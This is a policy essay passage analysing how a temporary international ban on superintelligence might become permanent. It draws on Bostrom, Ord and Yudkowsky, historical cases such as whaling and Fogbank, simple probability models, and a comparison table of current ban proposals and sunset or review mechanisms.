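Most of the evidence suggests that Bostrom's definition did not lead the field to ignore slowing down. The definition permits enormous delays, and his 2003 argument supports them whenever they add enough safety. He also rated a crunch as much less likely than a bang, so anyone who followed him should have worried far more about building superintelligence badly than about never building it. Taken alone, these ideas favour a long pause. But in 2002 he also believed that bans would fail and that an early superintelligence would protect us from other dangers, and these beliefs counted against a pause.

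The definition probably had more influence on the permanent options. Someone who thinks a ban on superintelligence would fail, and would be a catastrophe if it succeeded, has little reason to work out how people might live under one. The objection about the sun swallowing the Earth comes from the same source, or at least the same way of thinking, and it can make a proposal for a ten-year pause sound like one to stop forever.

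Yudkowsky's change of mind supports this division. In 2008 he regarded relinquishment as an impossible strategy, but by 2025 he was calling for a worldwide ban. He still seemed to want superintelligence eventually, so he could support a ban without giving up the hope behind Bostrom's definition. He only had to decide that every other strategy was even less likely to work.

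## How a temporary halt could become permanent

A ban meant to be temporary is an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense only if nobody ever lifts it. Even a ban that lasted five hundred years would be a short delay on his scale. A ban might become permanent because people lose the power to end it, or because every generation has that power but finds a reason not to use it.

### Governments that nobody can remove

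Governments fall to foreign armies, revolts and coups, or change course when their leaders die. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and surveillance could expose rebels before they organised. In a note to his 2013 paper, Bostrom suggests that ubiquitous surveillance and "neurochemical manipulation", presumably drugs that make people docile, might make such a regime impossible to overthrow. The fundamentalist movement that controls the world in his 2002 example would also be unlikely to change its mind.

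No government has come close to this. The East German secret police had about 90,000 employees and roughly twice as many informers in a country of 16 million, but the regime still fell in 1989. Computers that could follow every conversation would be far cheaper than informers, so history offers only limited reassurance.

A ban on superintelligence doesn't require monitoring people while inspectors can monitor data centres instead, but it gets harder to enforce as computing gets cheaper. Bostrom's 2026 paper mentions the extreme case of a pause that lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware and nobody can govern it any more. To keep the ban beyond that point, people would have to halt progress in computing generally or monitor everyone who owns a computer. Monitoring everyone would create the surveillance system that a regime would need to make itself impossible to remove.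 The 2013 paper warns that, without adequate safeguards, control on this scale brings its own serious risk of permanent stagnation. A mild ban could therefore become oppressive just because nobody lifted it in time.

The regime would also have to keep wanting the ban. Rulers who control everyone no longer need to fear that a rival will build a dangerous machine first, and they might want superintelligence for themselves, to cure their illnesses or tighten their hold. If they built it, the result might be a flawed realisation instead of permanent stagnation. Surveillance could thus keep a regime in power permanently without ensuring that the ban lasts, unless the ban was part of the regime's ideology.

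### Forgotten skills

People can also forget how to do the forbidden work. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview by 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord points out that some of the necessary skills are extremely concentrated. The Dutch company ASML may be the only one that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, so if it stopped, the world's capacity to make such chips might stop growing. Ord offers this as a way to make a ban effective, but it would also make the ban harder to undo a century later, when ASML's engineers would be dead and its suppliers would have turned to other work.

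Lost expertise rarely puts a technology out of reach for good, though. Recovering it usually just takes time and money. Around 1990 the United States stopped making Fogbank, a classified material used in nuclear warheads. When it needed more about a decade later, it no longer had the factory and had few records or experienced staff. Engineers eventually worked out the process again, but it took them years. Forgetting how to develop superintelligence would similarly make it slower and more expensive to resume, but something else would have to keep people from doing so for thousands of years.

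### Stigma and cautious officials

An official who lifts a ban just before a disaster will be blamed for it. If the official keeps the ban, nobody can identify the patients a superintelligence would have cured. Each year's decision is therefore biased towards caution, even if everyone involved is sincere. Meanwhile, students choose other subjects, and respectable scientists learn not to ask when the work might resume.

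Bostrom fears that stigma and bureaucracy could turn a moratorium into permanent relinquishment. Ord describes much the same process with approval. He thinks a moratorium probably gets easier to keep over time, though some people expect it to get harder as resentment builds. People come to regard the moratorium as normal, those who invested in the banned technology write off their losses, and nobody is eager to take their place. He compares this to the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which grew stronger when the Korean War ended without their use. Both may be right about the process, in which case anyone who wants a ban to last fifty years also has to consider how to keep it from lasting much longer.

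The moratorium on commercial whaling shows how a temporary halt can become hard to end. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to reduce commercial catch limits to zero within a few years and to reconsider the decision by 1990. Its scientists developed a method for setting safe quotas in the early 1990s, but the commission has never used it. Many member governments now oppose whaling regardless of how many whales there are, and lifting the moratorium would take three-quarters of the votes. Countries can still avoid the moratorium. Norway hunts under a formal objection, and Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

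Stigma can also fade. Research on the medical use of psychedelic drugs nearly stopped around 1970 and revived about a generation later. Many attitudes last for decades, but it would be surprising if an attitude to one technology survived ten thousand years of changes in religion, language and politics without coercion.

### Always next year

Bostrom suggests two ways people could postpone superintelligence indefinitely without ever deciding against it. One is that people steeply discount the near future. A swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but hesitates at the edge acts as if pleasure a minute from now were worth only about half as much as pleasure now, which is absurd as a general attitude to time.

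Suppose that launching a superintelligence brings 10 units of risk and fear immediately and 15 units of benefit later, and that people count anything not immediate at half its value. When they plan a launch for next year, they count the risk and fear as 5 and the benefit as 7.5, so they approve the plan. When the day comes, they count the risk and fear as 10 and the benefit still as 7.5, so they postpone the launch for a year. They can repeat this forever while sincerely intending to launch each time.

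A halt could also become permanent through turnover among the people in power, even if none of them is inconsistent. Those in power tend to be neither very old nor very ill, so they may have good reason to wait several decades. After those decades, a new cohort of healthy, middle-aged people has taken over and has its own reasons to wait.

As in the timing models, repeated postponement can continue only if the danger doesn't fall much. A ban that also stopped most safety research would leave every cohort with the same danger and much the same decision. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement wherever there are several independent developers. He is more concerned about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

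### Who can end a pause

The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends largely on who imposes it. Bostrom considers pauses imposed by a company ahead of its rivals, by a national government and by an international agreement.

A leading company could use some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. If it is six months ahead, it can test its system for six months before anyone catches up. A rival that catches up might agree to wait too, but the pause ends as more companies reach the same point. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement and is unlikely to become permanent, but it may be far too short. He estimates that current leads are a few months and says it is unclear who is ahead.

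A government can impose a much longer moratorium on all the companies in its territory. Bostrom expects this to create more bureaucracy and, if the rules exempt national security, to push work into military projects that are less open to scrutiny. He also thinks officials who adopt a moratorium for practical reasons are more likely to end it than politicians carried along by a movement that treats the idea of superintelligence as shameful. Such a movement could draw on both left and right in America. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how Sanders, the left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, the right-wing strategist, have found common cause against data centres. Still, a single country can't make humanity stagnate permanently as long as others are able and willing to continue.

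If all the capable states join an international prohibition and inspectors are effective, nobody anywhere can continue the work. Bostrom thinks the risk that a ban will turn into permanent relinquishment is greatest in this case. The enforcement system might also develop into a global tyranny. Looser enforcement is dangerous too, because work would continue in secret programmes and in the least cooperative states.

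Having several rivals creates a dilemma, because a rival that could break a ban too early could also keep it from becoming permanent. Suppose that five powers could each build superintelligence, and that each has a 1 per cent chance every year of breaking the ban. The ban then has only an 8 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. If a single authority controlled all the work, with the same 1 per cent chance of resuming it each year, the ban would have a 61 per cent chance. The single authority is therefore much better for someone who thinks safety research needs fifty years, but worse for someone who fears a permanent halt.

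However, the five powers are an unattractive safeguard. If a ban ends because somebody breaks it, the one who breaks it will probably be whoever is most reckless or desperate. It would be much better for the parties to keep a strict ban while keeping the ability to end it jointly.

Ord gives several reasons to think that the United States and China could agree on a strict ban, at least in the long run. If progress is gradual, he expects the danger to become obvious as systems improve, much as ordinary people saw the danger of Covid a couple of weeks after those studying the graphs. Racing to dominate the other side also looks less attractive because a country about to lose the value of its nuclear arsenal would have strong reason to threaten war first.

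He also thinks people give up on verification too quickly. During the Cold War, one superpower could saw its bombers in half and leave the pieces on the runway, where the other's spy planes could see them. The United States and China could each bring a million advanced chips to Geneva, test one another's and destroy them. Or they could entrust the chips to an international organisation that used them for humanitarian work. Either method would reduce both sides' capacity equally, but the second seems better for anyone worried about a permanent halt, because the owners could later take the chips back.

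### How long a plateau can last

The main reason to doubt that a halt would be permanent comes from Bostrom himself, who argues that a plateau is more likely to end over a longer period. His 2013 paper describes the present human condition as a narrow band between the technology people need to survive and technological maturity. He expects civilisation to leave this band eventually, in one direction or the other.

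If the Earth remains habitable for another billion years, a ban would have even a 50 per cent chance of lasting that long only if its chance of ending in any given year were about one in 1.4 billion. The oldest human institutions have lasted a few thousand years, and most have changed their purposes in that time.

This assumes that the yearly chance of lifting the ban stays the same. If Ord is right that a moratorium gets easier to keep, the chance falls over time, and a ban could become permanent without being very secure at the start. Suppose the chance is 1 per cent in the first year and falls smoothly, halving every fifty years. Other risks aside, the chance that people never lift the ban is about 49 per cent. If the yearly chance stopped falling at any level above zero, they would almost certainly lift it eventually. A permanent ban therefore needs something that keeps pushing the chance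 towards zero. Stigma and bureaucracy may lower it for a century or two, but only something like an unremovable regime seems capable of keeping it down indefinitely.

Nor does a plateau that is sure to break necessarily break upwards. Extinction during the ban would also be an existential catastrophe, so what matters is whether people lift the ban before something else destroys them. If u is the yearly chance that they lift it and d the yearly chance that they die out first, and both stay constant, the chance that they never lift it is approximately

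d / (u + d).

With u at 1 per cent and d at 0.1 per cent, the chance that a ban is humanity's last policy on superintelligence is 9 per cent. If u fell to 0.1 per cent, the chance would be 50 per cent, even though the ban would be expected to last only a few centuries before one of the two events happened.

Humanity seems very unlikely to live contentedly under a ban on superintelligence for a billion years. It is considerably more likely that a plague or a war will wipe out humanity while the ban is still in force. People could reduce that risk by improving their defences or by lifting the ban.

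### What people are asking for

Most prominent proposals for a ban would allow it to be lifted. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025 and Ord signed, calls for a prohibition until there is both "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable (quoted in a draft U.S. Senate bill, 2026). The institute's co-founder Max Tegmark defended the same conditional ban in a debate with the policy analyst Dean Ball (Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*).

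The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose has no end date, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually. The draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 aims to prevent "premature" superintelligence. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risks.

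Ord prefers the word "moratorium" to "pause", because "pause" suggests that people have already decided to develop superintelligence eventually. He doubts that they should want to, at least for the foreseeable future, and he would want at least half the people on Earth to think it a good idea first. He would keep the moratorium until people meet some standard, or for the foreseeable future, and let later generations lift it. He compares this to a parent who decides that the family won't go skydiving but might reconsider if a child produces good evidence that it is safe.

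Sanders and Representative Greg Casar do use the word "permanently". *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 press release from Sanders's office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI. The bill has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, gives a condition for ending the pause but none for lifting the ban. An earlier Sanders bill (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. The American protest group Stop AI also campaigns for a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence.

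| Proposal | What it would stop | Duration | Who could lift it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Until two conditions hold | No named body; after scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research on better algorithms | Unlimited | The member states, by agreement |
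| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | Large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence | Until development can proceed without catastrophic risks | The member states |
| Ord's moratorium | Systems beyond some level still to be chosen | Until people meet a standard, or for the foreseeable future | Later generations, if they think it right |
| Sanders and Casar: ban | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Permanent | Congress, by repeal; no stated condition |
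| Sanders and Casar: pause | Advanced AI development | Until a new regulator has set rules | The regulator, by completing its rules |
| U.S. Senate data-centre bill | Construction of new AI data centres | Until Congress passes a protective law | Congress |
| Stop AI's demand | Artificial superintelligence | Permanent | Nobody |

A later Congress could repeal a permanent American ban on superintelligence by passing another law, but ending a treaty with no end date might need the consent of many governments. Sanders and Casar would have the United States seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere. If it succeeded, repealing the American ban would no longer be enough to lift the prohibition.

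Sanders and Casar's ban is also broader than its name suggests. It covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That includes AGI and arguably some models already on sale. If such a ban were permanent and worldwide, humanity would lose many uses of AI that a narrower ban would allow.

The public might not draw these distinctions. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that 64 per cent of 2,000 American adults thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should. The figure shows wide support for stopping, but it combines people who want a conditional halt with people who want a permanent one. Even if good evidence of safety persuaded scientists, a large group that still said "never" could keep the statement's condition of strong public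 support from being met.

### End dates, reviews and conditions

A sunset clause ends a measure on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would set up a federal testing programme for advanced AI, which, according to Quiver Quantitative, would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A ban with a sunset clause would also end by default, so cautious officials and people who always want one more year would have to win a vote each time to extend it.

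Requiring regular renewal would make a ban considerably less safe. Suppose that researchers need fifty years, that a ban comes up for renewal every seven years, and that each vote has a 90 per cent chance of success. The ban would have only a 48 per cent chance of surviving all seven votes. Companies would also know in advance when it might end. Wiblin worries that computing power would build up during a moratorium and that many companies would gather just below the permitted level, ready to race when it ended. Ord replies that governments could also limit the supply of chips, which would reduce the danger but make the ban broader.

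A sunset clause does not guarantee that a halt will end, because governments can extend the halt indefinitely or renew it out of habit. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since.

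A review date is safer than an automatic expiry date, because development resumes only if people decide that it should. For the same reason, it does less to keep a halt from becoming permanent. The International Whaling Commission promised to reconsider its ban on commercial whaling by 1990, and the ban is still in force. Reviews of a halt to AI development would help most if they required officials to publish which treatments people were forgoing because of it, as well as which harms it was preventing.

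Conditions for lifting a safety ban suit its purpose better than a fixed date, since the risk may fall much faster or more slowly than anyone expects. But it is hard to write conditions that people can meet and judge. If a pause cannot end until a regulator issues rules, as under the Sanders and Casar bill, a regulator without money or staff can prolong the pause by doing nothing. A condition that requires scientific consensus might be impossible to meet if the ban also prevents the experiments that would settle the question. Supervised research on dangerous systems could provide the evidence, but it would also preserve skills and equipment that somebody might misuse.

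Ord admits that nobody may yet know the right conditions. He favours something like the ordinary standards of evidence for imposing a large risk on strangers, as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested. Ord imagines a panel of five judges deciding by majority on violations that are hard to define in advance. A similar panel could decide whether a condition for lifting the halt holds. This would make exact criteria unnecessary but give a few people enormous power over the future.

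These devices help against stigma, bureaucracy and postponement. They would do little against a regime that cannot be removed, which could rewrite the clause or appoint the judges. The better protection against such a regime is to keep inspectors focused on chips and buildings for as long as possible, divide control of them among several governments, and let any member leave after giving notice.

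A halt is less likely to become permanent if its treaty lets members withdraw, but a member could also withdraw to build what the treaty bans. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.
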